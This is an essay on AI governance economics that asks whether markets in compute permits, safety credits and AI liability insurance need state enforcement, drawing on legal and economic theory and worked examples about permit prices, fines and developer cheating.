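# Whether markets for compute permits, safety credits and AI liability insurance need state enforcement

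## What the three markets would trade

Market-based AI governance is an attempt to make AI companies more careful by putting a price on risky conduct or rewarding safe conduct. Governments have long regulated pollution this way. A regulator caps the total that factories may emit, issues permits up to that cap, and lets the factories trade them. Some writers now propose similar arrangements for advanced AI, including markets in permits to use large amounts of computing power ("compute"), credits for verified safety work, and insurance against the harm that AI systems do to other people.

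All three markets would need someone to administer them. For compute permits, someone has to decide what a permit allows, measure how much compute each company uses, and act against companies that train models without a permit. Companies, insurers and auditors could do some of this work among themselves, but some of it may need a body with the power to compel compliance, which in practice means a state.

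Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, the main survey of the field, examined insurance, auditing, procurement standards and the checks that investors make before they commit money. They credit such mechanisms with "embedding their own enforcement and incentive structures", though they do not claim that market forces alone can protect society. Their view is most plausible where an insurer or investor has money at stake and can refuse to do business with a careless developer. The buyer of a compute permit wants permission to use compute and has no such interest in anyone's conduct. Tradable permits and credits are not among the survey's four mechanisms, so applying its claim about self-enforcement to them requires further argument.

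Of the three, only insurance was on sale by late 2026. Tomei and colleagues reported commercial AI insurance ventures in January 2025. Compute permits and safety credits appear to exist only as proposals. For example, *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes permits for running models, and Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* proposes permits for training them.

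### One developer in three markets

Suppose a fictional company, Brindle, is a frontier developer, meaning one of the few companies that train the most capable AI models. It plans a training run (the long computation that produces a model) of 10²⁷ floating-point operations, or FLOPs. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Bornstein and Bedi say the largest models are approaching roughly this scale.

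Should Brindle go ahead? Tomei and colleagues describe the way a company would answer with a short formula for the risk-adjusted value of an investment:

RAV = E(X) − λ·σ(X)

Here E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) is the spread of possible returns, and λ measures how much the company dislikes that spread. If Brindle expects to earn $3 billion, with a spread of $1 billion and a λ of 0.5, the run is worth $2.5 billion to Brindle and goes ahead. But suppose the model also has a 1-in-100 chance of doing $400 billion of damage to strangers. The expected damage is $4 billion, more than the project's whole value, but the calculation leaves it out because E(X) covers only the company's own returns unless someone adds the rest. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a transaction an externality. For example, a driver who joins a crowded road slows everyone behind without paying for their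 lost time.

The permit market would act on the amount of compute Brindle uses, through a cap-and-trade scheme that fixes the total number of permits and lets holders trade them. For example, an angling authority that wants no more than 1,000 trout taken from a lake each season could print 1,000 tags, require one for every fish, and let anglers sell the tags they do not need. The issuer of compute permits can auction them or give them away. A common way to give them away is grandfathering, which Bornstein and Bedi write as A = γ × H, where a company's allowance A is its historical use H scaled down by a factor γ between zero and one. If Brindle used 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP on large runs last year and γ is 0.75, it receives permits for 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It must buy permits for the other 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in its planned run from developers with some to spare, or shrink the run.

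Safety credits would use a different design, called baseline-and-credit. Participants that beat a set standard earn credits for the difference, and those that fall short must buy them. If a water company set a baseline of 200 litres a day for each household, a family that used 150 would earn 50 credits, and a family that used 250 would have to buy 50. As Bornstein and Bedi point out, such a scheme puts no ceiling on the total, since every new household that stays under the baseline adds both credits and consumption. For Brindle, the baseline might be a test in which outsiders try to make a model help with a forbidden task. If the standard is five successes in a thousand attempts and Brindle's model allows two, Brindle has credits to sell. The total risk from AI could still rise if enough new developers enter, even if each is a little better than the baseline.

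Credits, unlike trout tags, can also reward improvements that would have happened anyway. The family that used 150 litres may have been on holiday. If so, it gets paid for water it would have saved without the credit, and whoever buys its credits can then use more water than before. A credited improvement should be one that would not have happened without the credit, a condition called additionality. Brindle may have fixed its model because a large customer insisted on it, and nobody could tell that from a test score.

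Liability insurance pays out after harm has occurred. Liability is the legal duty to pay for damage one has done to others. A liability insurer covers that cost, usually up to a limit, in return for a regular payment called a premium. If Brindle's model wipes a hospital's records and the hospital wins in court, the insurer pays. An insurer that can tell careful developers from careless ones will charge the careful ones less, which could encourage Brindle to take more care before anything goes wrong.

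It has two well-known difficulties. The first is moral hazard, the tendency of people to take less care once somebody else bears the loss. Drivers who buy full cover on a hire car, for example, park it in tighter spaces. The second is that a court cannot collect more than the defendant has. An uninsured driver with $2,000 in the bank who wrecks someone else's $90,000 car loses only $2,000. Lawyers call such a person judgment-proof, and a large company can be judgment-proof too if the harm is large enough. If everything Brindle owns is worth $10 billion, a 1-in-100 chance of a $400 billion disaster costs it an expected $100 million at most, however strict the law, and the run still looks like a good investment. The remaining $3.9 billion of expected harm falls on the strangers.

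### Compute and permission to use it

A market in compute permits is different from a market in compute, which already exists and is very large. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets, cites an estimate by Federico Bandi that the AI hardware in place at the end of 2025 provided services worth between $430 billion and $1.3 trillion a year.

This market trades time on chips. If each of Brindle's rented processors performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the run needs about 700 million chip-hours, which would cost $1.4 billion at $2 an hour. Companies mostly buy this time by private negotiation. Salmon (2025), in *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute*, describes an executive calling Amazon or the cloud company CoreWeave for a quote. The CFTC's *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) similarly describes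 a fragmented market in which prices are set in opaque two-party deals and vary dramatically between providers, regions and types of contract.

During 2026 several exchanges tried to build a public futures market on top of this private one. A compute future is an agreement about the rental price of a chip at a later date. Most of the proposed contracts settle in cash, so nobody delivers any computing. Brindle might buy futures on 100 million chip-hours at $2. If the going rate at expiry is $2.30, it collects $30 million, which covers the extra rent on those hours. If the rate has dropped to $1.70, it pays $30 million but rents more cheaply. A cloud provider worried about falling rents can take the other side.

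In August 2026 CME Group (2026), the Chicago exchange company, announced that two such contracts would launch on 5 October, each representing a month's rent of a particular Nvidia chip. The CFTC issued its request for comment the same month, and CME missed its launch date, as Campbell had reported it would in *Wall Street's GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*. According to Bautzer (2026), in *CFTC accused of 'double standards' on compute futures*, CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, questioned the length of the review because the prediction-market exchange Kalshi already offered something similar. Two more exchanges, Nodal and Architect, were still seeking approval in mid-November, according to Srinivasan (2026) in *Compute Desk raises $45m to build clearing infrastructure for compute futures*. Trading began sooner in Europe, where a venue supervised by the Cypriot securities regulator opened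 four contracts on 3 December. They settle against rental indexes from Compute Desk (2026), which collects prices from private deals. The company announcement *Perpetuals.com and Compute Desk Bring Benchmark-Settled GPU Compute Futures* (2026) gives 8 January 2027 as the end date of the American review of CME's contracts. It gives no trading volumes, and it is too early to know whether many companies will use the European contracts.

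None of this gives anybody permission to train a model, or limits how many models anybody trains. Chip-hours are useful whatever the law is. If a government repealed its permit scheme overnight, Brindle's chip-hours would still train its model, and they might even rent for more, because developers that the cap had held back would now want chips too. Brindle's permits would be worthless, because a permit is worth only what it would cost to act without one. Permits would also lose their value, though more slowly, if the law stayed in force and nobody checked.

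Bornstein and Bedi separate the two prices in their model of a permit scheme. A developer bears a cost *a* for each operation, which covers electricity, cooling and other infrastructure, and permission for that operation has a separate market price *b*. Without a working cap, *b* falls to zero and *a* does not change.

A thriving compute market could still help a permit market, because it brings standard units and good records. Christoph emphasizes that cloud providers already track use to the chip-hour for billing. But a bill is trustworthy partly because the customer would prefer an undercount and the provider an overcount. Once each chip-hour also uses up a costly permit, both could gain from a low official count, the customer by saving permits and the provider by selling more computing, so the same meter would need a different kind of supervision.

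### Five jobs, and who might do them

The question of whether a market "needs the state" is too broad to answer without separating the jobs that any such market depends on: defining the right, limiting its supply, verifying the facts, punishing breaches, and securing title and settling disputes. Each job raises its own question in each market.

| Job | Compute permits | Safety credits | AI liability insurance |
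|---|---|---|---|
| Defining the right | Who decides which uses of compute need a permit? | Who sets the baseline, and in what unit? | Who decides what a developer owes to those it harms? |
| Limiting supply | Who fixes the cap and keeps to it? | Who refuses credit for improvements that would have come anyway? | Who stops an insurer from selling more cover than it can pay for? |
| Verifying the facts | Who counts the FLOP? | Who tests the model? | Who establishes what caused the loss? |
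| Punishing breaches | What happens to a developer that trains without a permit? | What happens to one that cheats on the test? | What happens to one that hides risks from its insurer, or buys no cover? |
| Securing title and settling disputes | Who keeps the register of owners? | Who bears the loss when a credit turns out to be false? | Who makes an insurer pay a claim that it disputes? |

Enforcement can also take several forms. A legislature can write a duty into statute. An agency can license, inspect and fine. A court can award damages and have officers seize property if the loser does not pay. Private parties can use milder tools, by putting penalties and deposits into a contract or forming a club, such as an exchange or an industry body, that expels members who break its rules.

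Real markets, such as compute futures, mix these forms. Private companies define what is traded by writing the method for calculating the rental index. They also check the transactions that go into it, although the CFTC has asked whether it should allow contracts that settle on data it cannot observe or verify. In the United States the exchange punishes misconduct, but the Commodity Exchange Act requires it to have the means to detect, investigate and sanction it. This is one of 23 "core principles" that the Act imposes on every futures exchange. An exchange may certify its own new contracts as compliant with the law or ask the CFTC for approval, but either way it must submit the terms before trading starts. A clearing organisation then makes sure that the losers pay the winners. Nobody limits the supply of chip-hours, because a commercial market has no use for a cap, but a permit market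 would have nothing to sell without one.

Futures traders set their own rules before the state regulated them. The CFTC quotes a 1982 Supreme Court opinion on the grain exchanges of the nineteenth century, where traders drew up the rules and the standard terms for quantity, quality, delivery and payment. The state can also act first. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes that governments set the goals for AI regulation, license private regulators and require developers to buy oversight from them. The private regulators would work out the methods and compete for developers' business.

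The grain traders had an advantage that a permit market would lack. A buyer who received bad wheat bore the loss and had reason to complain, so the members of the exchange policed each other out of self-interest. In Brindle's case, most of the expected harm falls on people outside any exchange or contract. A club of careful developers could expel Brindle for training without a permit, but it could not stop the training run. It would also have no power over a developer that never joined, unless its members controlled something that developer needed, such as chips or cloud capacity.

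## The theory that markets are made by law

The constitutive view of law holds that law helps to create markets, because nobody can buy or sell until somebody has settled what an owner owns, what a sale transfers and who pays for damage. Some lawyers and economists have argued this for about a century, disputing the common assumption that markets exist before governments intervene in them. The view comes in weaker and stronger versions, and the strongest implies that a private club could not run a compute permit market.

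### Law inside an ordinary sale

Robert Hale, an American lawyer and economist, applied the argument to property. His *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923) answered a textbook by Thomas Nixon Carver, who wanted government to prevent violence and fraud, enforce contracts and otherwise mostly leave the economy alone. Carver thought that a government protecting property merely stops other people from using force against the owner. Hale replied that the police can also stop someone who uses no force, such as a passer-by who quietly takes a bag of peanuts from an unattended cart. The government compels everybody else to leave the peanuts alone, and their owner can then release a buyer from that duty for five cents.

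On this account, part of what anyone buys in a shop is a permit. Someone who buys peanuts also gets food, which would be just as nourishing in a country without laws. A compute permit only releases its buyer from a duty, so it would be useless if that duty didn't exist.

Hale traced only some bargaining power to law. He wrote that customers can withhold their cash because the law protects their ownership of it, but that law neither creates nor destroys workers' power to withhold their labour. He also did not mean "coercion" as a criticism, so a defender of free markets could accept his description. However, he was describing countries that already have police and courts. A peanut seller can also keep people away from his peanuts by locking his cart, and Hale's argument does not show that only a state could do this.

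The economist John Commons extended the point to trade in 1924. *Legal institutionalism* (Deakin, Gindis and colleagues, 2017), a modern restatement of the constitutive view, credits him among others with observing that an exchange transfers property rights along with the goods. The buyer of a stolen car possesses it, in the sense that he controls it, but he has no title, so a court can make him give it back. Deakin and colleagues complain that economists often miss this difference between possession and property. One of their examples is Armen Alchian's definition of a property right as the probability that a person's decision about a resource will determine how it is used. By that definition, a thief who can keep the car hidden has a strong property right in it.

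In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Ronald Coase (1960) imagined a rancher whose steers stray onto a neighbouring farm. Two steers destroy $3 worth of crops a year and three destroy $6 worth, so the third steer costs the farmer $3. If the rancher has to pay for damage, he will keep the third steer only if it earns him more than $3. If he does not have to pay, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to get rid of it, so he will again keep it only if it earns him more than that. As long as bargaining costs nothing, the herd ends up the same size whether or not the rancher has to pay for damage.

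This result became famous as an argument for leaving such problems to private bargains, but Coase added that the neighbours must first know whether the rancher is liable. Without that starting point, he wrote, "there can be no market transactions to transfer and recombine" the rights. The farmer cannot pay the rancher to give up a right to trample crops until both know whether the rancher has that right.

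Bargaining is also much harder when there are many victims. The economists William Baumol and Wallace Oates objected in 1971 that it was hard to imagine everyone in a metropolitan area negotiating with its polluters. The strangers whom Brindle's model might harm are even worse placed to bargain, because they do not know beforehand that they will be the victims. For them to have any right against Brindle before the harm occurs, someone else has to define it.

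In a 1988 essay, Coase observed that stock and commodity exchanges, which economists like to treat as nearly perfect markets, regulate their members' dealings in great detail, apart from anything the government requires. They can do this because trading happens in one place and the exchange controls who can take part. A private legal system would be very difficult to set up where trading facilities are scattered among many owners with different interests, and traders there have to depend on the state's legal system, he wrote in a passage quoted by Deakin and colleagues.

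Other writers make the same case about whole economies. In *The Great Transformation* (1944), Karl Polanyi argued that British governments deliberately built the country's free markets through legislation, including the 1834 reform of poor relief, which pushed people into wage work. Steven Vogel's *Marketcraft* (2018) compares the United States and Japan and treats making markets as a basic task of government. Geoffrey Hodgson, a co-author of *Legal institutionalism*, draws a fairly modest conclusion from Polanyi. His *The Enforcement of Contracts and Property Rights* (2003) argues that markets cannot function properly without some state intervention.

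Private lawyers write some of this law. In *The Code of Capital* (2019), Katharina Pistor, another co-author, describes how they use property, contract and company law to turn land, debts and ideas into assets that courts will protect. In her lecture series *The Laws of Capitalism*, she argues that lawyers who choose the right legal form can do this with anything. A patent, for instance, turns an idea into something its owner can sell or pledge for a loan. Sissoko (2020), in *Modern legal practice as the engine of inequality*, an essay on Pistor's book, emphasizes that experts constantly change this legal code. Lawyers would give compute permits the same attention. If the law required permits for any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, Brindle's lawyers would soon ask whether ten consecutive runs of 10²⁶ FLOP count as one.

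### Rights that exist because a government issues them

Pollution rights exist only once a law creates them, unlike cars or crops, which existed before there were laws about them. John Dales, a University of Toronto economist who was working on the pollution of the Great Lakes, called for "markets in pollution rights" in *Pollution, Property and Prices* (1968). In this early form of cap-and-trade, a government would choose how much waste the water should take and sell rights up to that total.

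Suppose a paper mill and a tannery each put 100 tons of waste into a lake, and the government issues 100 rights to discharge one ton each, giving half to each firm. The mill can cut its waste for $10 a ton and the tannery for $40. If they cannot trade rights, each cuts 50 tons and the total cost is $2,500. If they can, the mill cuts all 100 tons for $1,000 and sells its 50 rights to the tannery at some price between $10 and $40. The lake receives 100 tons in both cases, but trading saves $1,500.

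Most economists of the time preferred a tax equal to the damage done by each extra ton of pollution. According to *Efficiency without Optimality* (Berta, 2020), Dales thought nobody could calculate this damage, which includes illness and spoiled scenery, and he expected setting the charges to be "a nightmare". A government could choose a level of pollution and adjust the tax until it got there, but he thought the repeated adjustments would be expensive to administer. His alternative was to "devise an ownership system and then let a price system develop".

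In Dales's scheme, officials do all the work of running the market except setting the price. He regarded the total as a political decision on which economists could offer no significant help, though they could say a great deal about how to carry it out. In 1972, as Berta recounts, W. David Montgomery proved that a competitive permit market can meet a given standard at the least total cost to the firms it regulates. The proof takes the standard as given, so it would hold equally well for one that was far too lax.

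Following Coase, Dales distinguished between owning a thing and owning a right to use it, and he did not want to sell the lakes themselves. Others wanted to go further. MacReynolds (1974), a research associate at Cornell University, blamed "the force of government" for the failure to control pollution and urged the extension of markets to new areas. The economist he was writing to replied that private ownership of air and water would not produce desirable results, and asked him to imagine a private owner of the air over New York and New Jersey. Such an owner could have issued pollution rights without waiting for Congress. But it would have needed a way to stop people from using the air without paying, and a court would have had to agree that it owned the air.

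### Order that nobody designed

The Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek thought people overestimate how much of the law was designed. He argued in 1973 that law is older than legislation. People followed rules about promises and possessions long before there were statutes, much as they followed grammar before there were grammar books. Benson, writing in the same tradition, says free markets and the law that supports them tend to evolve spontaneously through similar processes. He believes people develop rules mainly because they want to become better off and find that respecting each other's property and contracts helps.

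Hayek's work supports the case against designing rules centrally more than the case against enforcing them centrally. Deakin and colleagues say that he saw custom as the essence of law, but *Custom, Reason, and the Common Law* (2007) argues that he gave custom a secondary place and cared more about the work of judges. Kliemt notes in *The nature and significance of the political ideal* that both Hayek and the economist James Buchanan accepted that a state must guarantee enforcement among large numbers of people.

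The economist Yoram Barzel made a different objection. He distinguished between an economic right, which is a person's ability to enjoy a thing, and a legal right, which the state recognizes and enforces. Legal rights usually strengthen economic ones, but he thought that people could have either without the other. A farmer in a lawless province who keeps his grain behind a thick barn door has an economic right to it, while a commuter whose stolen bicycle the police will never find has only a legal right to the bicycle. On this view, Alchian's definition deliberately measures control because control explains how people behave, so its treatment of thieves is not a mistake.

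Edward Stringham goes further than Hayek. His *Private Governance* (2015) argues that private rule-makers, from early stock exchanges to modern payment companies, have kept order in sophisticated markets where courts gave little help.

Hodgson (2009) had replied to this tradition six years earlier in *On the institutional foundations of law*, arguing that custom cannot explain why people follow complex systems of law, often with no obvious incentive. He says law proper began when people broke with custom and somebody with higher authority had to judge between them. In a 2003 paper, he had already questioned the evidence for private order. He observed that the usual examples involve a few traders who can recognize a cheat, or a family or ethnic group whose members all suffer if one of them breaks an agreement. Most also involve fairly simple rules, and a large market of strangers has none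 of these advantages.

Private order is also hard to start, according to an argument by Amitai Aviram that Deakin and colleagues adopt. A club keeps its members honest by threatening to expel them, but a new club has little to offer, so the threat is weak. Private legal systems therefore tend to grow out of existing institutions. Some may well survive unaided once they are running, and Deakin and colleagues distinguish explaining how an order began from explaining why it lasts.

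Deakin and colleagues also think that courts matter even when nobody uses them. Most business disputes never reach a judge, but both sides know that they could, and this affects how they settle. Deakin and colleagues borrow a comparison with peacetime armies, which people sometimes judge by how little they have to fight. This is plausible but hard to show from how rarely people sue, because lawsuits could be rare whether or not the threat of court influences traders. To tell the difference, one would need to find a market whose traders know that no court will help them.

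The dispute is partly about the definition of "law". Deakin and colleagues use the word for rules that involve a state, though they admit that a broader definition is possible. On their definition, "markets need law" already implies that markets need a state, whereas Hayek would agree with the claim if "law" were defined more broadly. In 2003 Hodgson himself called it an open question whether some strong institution other than the state could do what the state does for markets.

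### Needing rules and needing a state

People often conflate three recurring claims in this literature: that markets need rules, that the rules need a state, and that the thing traded exists only because of rules.

Almost everyone accepts that markets need rules. Hayek, Benson and Stringham write at length about where those rules come from, and they disagree with Hodgson about how much a state has to do. Even if Stringham is right about ordinary goods, and grain traders could manage indefinitely without courts or police, this would tell us little about compute permits, because grain, unlike a permit, exists without rules.

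In terms of Alchian's probability, a farmer with a strong barn might still have an 80 percent chance of deciding what happens to his grain without any law, but a permit adds nothing to Brindle's chance of finishing its run unless there are rules about training. If the rules stop one unpermitted run in ten, a permit raises that chance from 90 percent to 100 percent, and if they stop nine in ten, it raises the chance from 10 percent to 100 percent. Fines for unpermitted runs would also add to the permit's value. Barzel's distinction was meant to show that control of a thing can survive without the law, but a permit gives its holder control only because the rules stop or penalize those who lack one.

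Safety credits also exist only through rules. Brindle's testing makes its model safer with or without laws, but a credit is a record that the model beat a baseline, so there can be no credit without a baseline. A credit also needs a buyer, and nobody will pay for one unless a regulator, a customer or an insurer demands it.

An AI liability insurer's promise to pay is a contract, and two companies with reputations to protect might keep to it without a court. But the promise covers Brindle's duty to compensate people it has harmed. Customers could write that duty into their own contracts, but strangers have no contract with Brindle, so it owes them compensation only if some rule binds it without its agreement.

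### Rights that private bodies create

None of this proves that the rules have to be public, because private bodies have also created valuable rights. From 1868 until 2005, a broker who wanted to trade on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange generally had to buy a "seat" from a departing member. The exchange limited the number of seats, and brokers paid a great deal for them. The seats were tradable permissions under a cap, much like Dales's pollution rights, but a private club issued them and no statute had created them.

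Such seats still depended on public law, as the US Supreme Court case *Hyde v. Woods* (1876) illustrates. A member of a San Francisco exchange had gone bankrupt, owing money to fellow members and to outsiders. The exchange's rules gave the members first claim on the proceeds from selling his seat. The court held that the seat was property but upheld the rule, because the seat had carried that condition from the start. The exchange had defined the right and written its terms, but only a public court could enforce those terms against outside creditors who had never agreed to them.

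The New York exchange also had power only over its own premises. It could use trespass law to keep other brokers off its floor, but for decades many of them traded in the street outside, in a market that later became the American Stock Exchange. An angling club that owned a lake could likewise issue trout tags without Parliament's help, but it could not sell permission to fish in the sea.

Bitcoin is a harder case for anyone who believes that such rights need a state. A bitcoin exists only because a network of computers follows certain rules. No government issued it, and people were trading it before courts had decided whether it was property. But the network needs no police because its rules govern only entries in its own ledger, and an entry that breaks them is worthless. A permit scheme can't rely on this, because a developer that ignores it still ends up with a working AI model.

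A private issuer of compute permits would therefore need the cooperation of the chip manufacturers and the largest cloud companies. If they agreed to serve only permit holders, the permits would be worth money even without a statute. Aviram's objection would not apply, since access to chips is valuable from the first day. The arrangement would also satisfy Coase's condition better than most markets do, because so few companies supply advanced chips. But each supplier would have to turn away paying customers, who could then buy from any rival that broke the agreement. Competition law in many countries also restricts agreements among competitors about whom to serve, so the suppliers might need a government's permission to enforce the permits themselves.

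### Predictions for the three markets

The constitutive view predicts that the price of compute permits will depend on whether somebody can stop unpermitted training. If a voluntary club's permits kept a substantial price for several years, even though members could leave at any time and non-members could buy all the chips they wanted, that would seriously weaken the claim that a permit exists only through binding rules. One would first have to rule out speculation, because buyers might be paying in the hope that a government would later recognize the permits. If chip suppliers successfully ran a permit scheme without public backing, that would count against the claim that the rules need a state, but not against the claim that permits need binding rules.

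The prediction is less stark for safety credits, because customers and insurers can create some demand without a statute. But trading should still grow sharply when a law requires developers below the baseline to buy credits. If such a law barely changed the number of credits developers bought or the price, the state would matter less here than Deakin and colleagues suppose. It would matter even less if the private body issuing the credits regularly rejected claims from the developers who paid its fees.

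If markets are made by law, AI liability insurance should depend on liability law. A company loses money under any legal system if its own servers burn down, so it has a reason to insure them anywhere. But how much it loses by harming strangers depends on whether they can make it pay. Suppose two developers have the same model and the same safety record, but one is in a country where courts award damages for harm done by AI and the other is in a country where a statute shields developers from such claims. The first should buy much more cover against claims by strangers. Premiums should also change when a legislature changes the liability rules, even if the models stay the same. If the two developers bought the same cover at the same price, the theory would be wrong about this market, unless they bought it because their customers' contracts required it.

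## What gives a compute permit its price

The price of a compute permit depends on how scarce permits are and on what happens to a developer that has too few. The two main proposals contain little detail on those consequences. Christoph does not specify the size of the penalties, and Bornstein and Bedi assume in their mathematics that every developer complies. Economists have studied this question for pollution permits since the 1980s, and many of their findings also apply to compute.

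### Permits for training and permits for use

Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, proposes that a regulator decide which training runs are high-stakes, using compute thresholds and other signs of capability. The regulator would cap the total compute available for those runs in each period, and developers would buy and trade permits. His main addition to ordinary cap-and-trade is a risk multiplier. Independent evaluators would assess each developer's safeguards, and the developer would need more or fewer permits for the same run depending on what they found. He compares this to banking, where regulators require more capital against riskier assets.

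Suppose one permit covers 10²⁴ FLOP and costs $1 million. Brindle's run of 10²⁷ FLOP would normally need 1,000 permits. A multiplier of 0.8 for good safeguards would lower that to 800, and a multiplier of 1.5 for poor ones would raise it to 1,500, so good safeguards could save Brindle $700 million. If permits cost only $10,000 each, the same safeguards would save $7 million, which is little to a company that spends $1.4 billion on chip time. Certifying the multiplier is hard, but even a perfect multiplier gives developers little reason to improve their safeguards when permits are cheap.

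The multiplier can also loosen the cap. If every developer earned a multiplier of 0.8, 10,000 permits would cover as much compute as 12,500 would without it. The regulator would have to either issue fewer permits as developers became safer or accept more training.

A permit price without a multiplier might not make developers safer. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models a race in which each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. Performance is p = B·X_p^β and safety is s = A·X_s^α·p^(−θ), where X_p and X_s are the compute used for performance and safety, and s is the odds of avoiding a disaster. The exponents α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with compute, and θ measures how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe. When the developers are identical, a higher compute price makes a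 disaster less likely only if θ is greater than α/β.

For example, suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a price rise leads developers to halve both kinds of spending. If θ is 2, the odds of avoiding disaster improve by 41 percent, because weaker systems are much easier to make safe. If θ is 0.5, the odds get 16 percent worse, because the lost safety work outweighs the benefit of weaker systems. Jensen and colleagues checked their condition by computer at many settings but did not prove it, and they do not estimate θ for real systems. Their result is still a good reason for Christoph to reward safeguards directly.

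Bornstein and Bedi have other aims. They want to reduce the energy that AI uses and help smaller companies compete, so their permits cover inference, which means running a finished model for customers. They fear that a cap on training would damage research. Each company would receive free permits according to the formula

A = O × B × C

Here O is the number of operations the company performs, B is a benchmark for energy use per operation, and C is an "assistance factor", normally 1, which the authority could raise to reward clean energy or lower to punish earlier violations. The company divides A by its own energy use per operation to find how many operations its permits cover.

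Suppose a company performs 10 units of operations and uses 25 percent more energy per operation than the benchmark. With C at 1, its permits cover 8 units. If it expands to 20 units, its permits cover 16. A company that meets the benchmark receives permits for all its operations, however many it performs, so the formula does not fix the total number of permits. Bornstein and Bedi expect the benchmark to fall each year and bring total operations down with it, but a benchmark that is 10 percent stricter will not reduce the total if companies perform 50 percent more operations. The European carbon market's version uses a two-year average of output, which only delays the effect. Bornstein and Bedi call their scheme cap-and-trade, but it behaves more like baseline-and-credit.

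### A price taken as given

Bornstein and Bedi also offer a small mathematical model to show that their scheme would reduce computing. A developer that uses x units of compute suffers a loss of x^(−k) because its model is imperfect, and pays a cost of a for each unit. It does best by using

x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1))

With k = 1 and a = 0.01, that is 10 units. Now let permits trade at a price b. Every unit the developer uses is a unit of permission it can't sell, so the full cost of a unit becomes a + b, and its best choice falls to

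x = (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1))

If b is also 0.01, the developer uses 7.07 units. With an allowance of 10, it sells the remaining 2.93.

Bornstein and Bedi describe the reduction as provable because use falls in this way for any positive price b, but they assume that the price is positive. The developer's allowance does not appear in the formula for its use, so a developer with permits for 5 units and one with permits for 500 would both use 7.07 units. In a real market, the price would have to come from the allowances.

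Suppose all developers are identical and each holds permits for 10 units. At a price of 0.01, every developer wants to sell 2.93 units and nobody wants to buy. The price falls to zero, the only price at which nobody wants to sell, and each developer uses all 10 units. The authority would have to cut the average allowance to 7.07 units to support a price of 0.01. If it gave each developer 8 units, the price would settle at about 0.0056.

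The model also depends on the constraint x + y ≤ F, which means that the units a developer uses plus the units it sells cannot exceed its allowance F. Without this constraint, the developer would sell an unlimited number of permits, since each sale brings in b and costs nothing. A reliable register of owners would stop it from selling permits it doesn't have, but not from selling all 10 of its permits and then running its chips anyway.

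In the model, a developer does much better by cheating like this than by obeying the scheme. Its payoff is −0.2 without any scheme, −0.183 if it obeys and −0.1 if it sells every permit and carries on as before. (The payoffs are negative because the model counts costs but no revenue from customers.) If every developer tried to sell its permits for this reason, the price would be zero, no matter how few permits the authority had issued.

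Bornstein and Bedi say that the authority would penalize violators harshly, but not how harshly. The most specific punishment they mention is a lower assistance factor, which would give an offender fewer free permits the next year. That would hurt the offender only if permits had a price then, so it could not support the price by itself.

### How large the fine must be

A real scheme would need penalties in place of that constraint. Suppose an authority audits each developer with probability q, its audits always find a breach, and the fine for each missing permit is f. A risk-neutral developer, meaning one that weighs only average gains and losses, will buy a permit at price b only if

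b ≤ q × f

If a permit costs $1 million and the chance of an audit is 20 percent, the fine must be at least $5 million for going without a permit to cost as much, on average, as buying one. If an offender must also buy the missing permit, a $4 million fine is enough, because getting caught then costs $5 million in total. These fines are too low if auditors miss some breaches. If they miss half, the chance of detection falls to 10 percent, and the fine must be at least $10 million, or $9 million if the offender must also buy the permit.

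The expected fine for training without a permit also limits the permit price. If the cap is very tight, developers might be willing to pay $3 million for a permit rather than shrink their training runs. But with a 20 percent chance of detection and a $5 million fine, the expected fine is $1 million, and none of them will pay more than that for a permit because cheating would be cheaper. Lowering the cap further would increase unpermitted training without raising the price.

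Raising the fine deters cheating only as long as the offender can pay it. Brindle needs 1,000 permits for its run and has 600, so it could save $400 million by not buying the other 400. If audits catch 20 percent of offenders, the fine must be $5 million per permit, or $2 billion in total, which Brindle can pay out of its $10 billion in assets. If audits catch only 2 percent, the fine must be $50 million per permit, or $20 billion in total, which would make Brindle judgment-proof. Its expected loss would be at most 2 percent of $10 billion, or $200 million. That is less than the $400 million it would save, so it would cheat however large the fine was. To deter Brindle, the authority needs a detection rate of at least 4 percent. To deter a start-up with assets of $500 million from skipping the same 400 permits, it needs a rate of at least 80 percent.

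Large fines can also encourage larger violations. If the fine for being 400 permits short would already bankrupt a developer, the developer has nothing more to lose by being 800 short.

One remedy is to collect money before the computing begins. Bornstein and Bedi discuss deposits that a company would pay before training and get back later if the model proved efficient or caused no safety problems. A similar deposit could cover missing permits, so that the authority would not need to recover the money from a failed company. A scheme could also require the permit at an earlier stage, since it is easier to stop an unlicensed data centre from opening than to find a forbidden calculation inside a licensed one. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) discusses a plan by Larsen and colleagues in which companies would bid for tradable permits to build computing capacity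 and robots inside special economic zones, and the state would pay the proceeds to citizens as a dividend. According to the paper, evasion would be relatively hard because companies would pay before building, especially if officials monitored the zones closely.

### Cheating and the market price

Malik (1990), in *Markets for Pollution Control when Firms Are Noncompliant*, studied firms that face unannounced audits and fines that grow with the size of the breach. If the chance of an audit is fixed, or depends only on the size of the breach, a cheating firm pollutes as much as an honest firm would at the same permit price, but holds too few permits to cover its pollution. The reduced demand for permits lowers their price, so both honest and cheating firms pollute more.

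Suppose identical developers in the inference model have allowances of 7.07 units each. If they all obey, each uses 7.07 units and the permit price is 0.01. If the expected fine for an extra unit is only 0.005, the price can't rise above that, each developer uses 8.16 units, and total computing exceeds the cap by 15 percent. The price halves but stays above zero, so an official who saw only the price might think the scheme was working.

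A high permit price can also be misleading. Malik found that cheating could raise the price above what it would be if every company complied, provided that holding more permits makes an audit less likely. A developer might then buy permits partly to look compliant. A regulator would encourage this by auditing the companies with the fewest permits.

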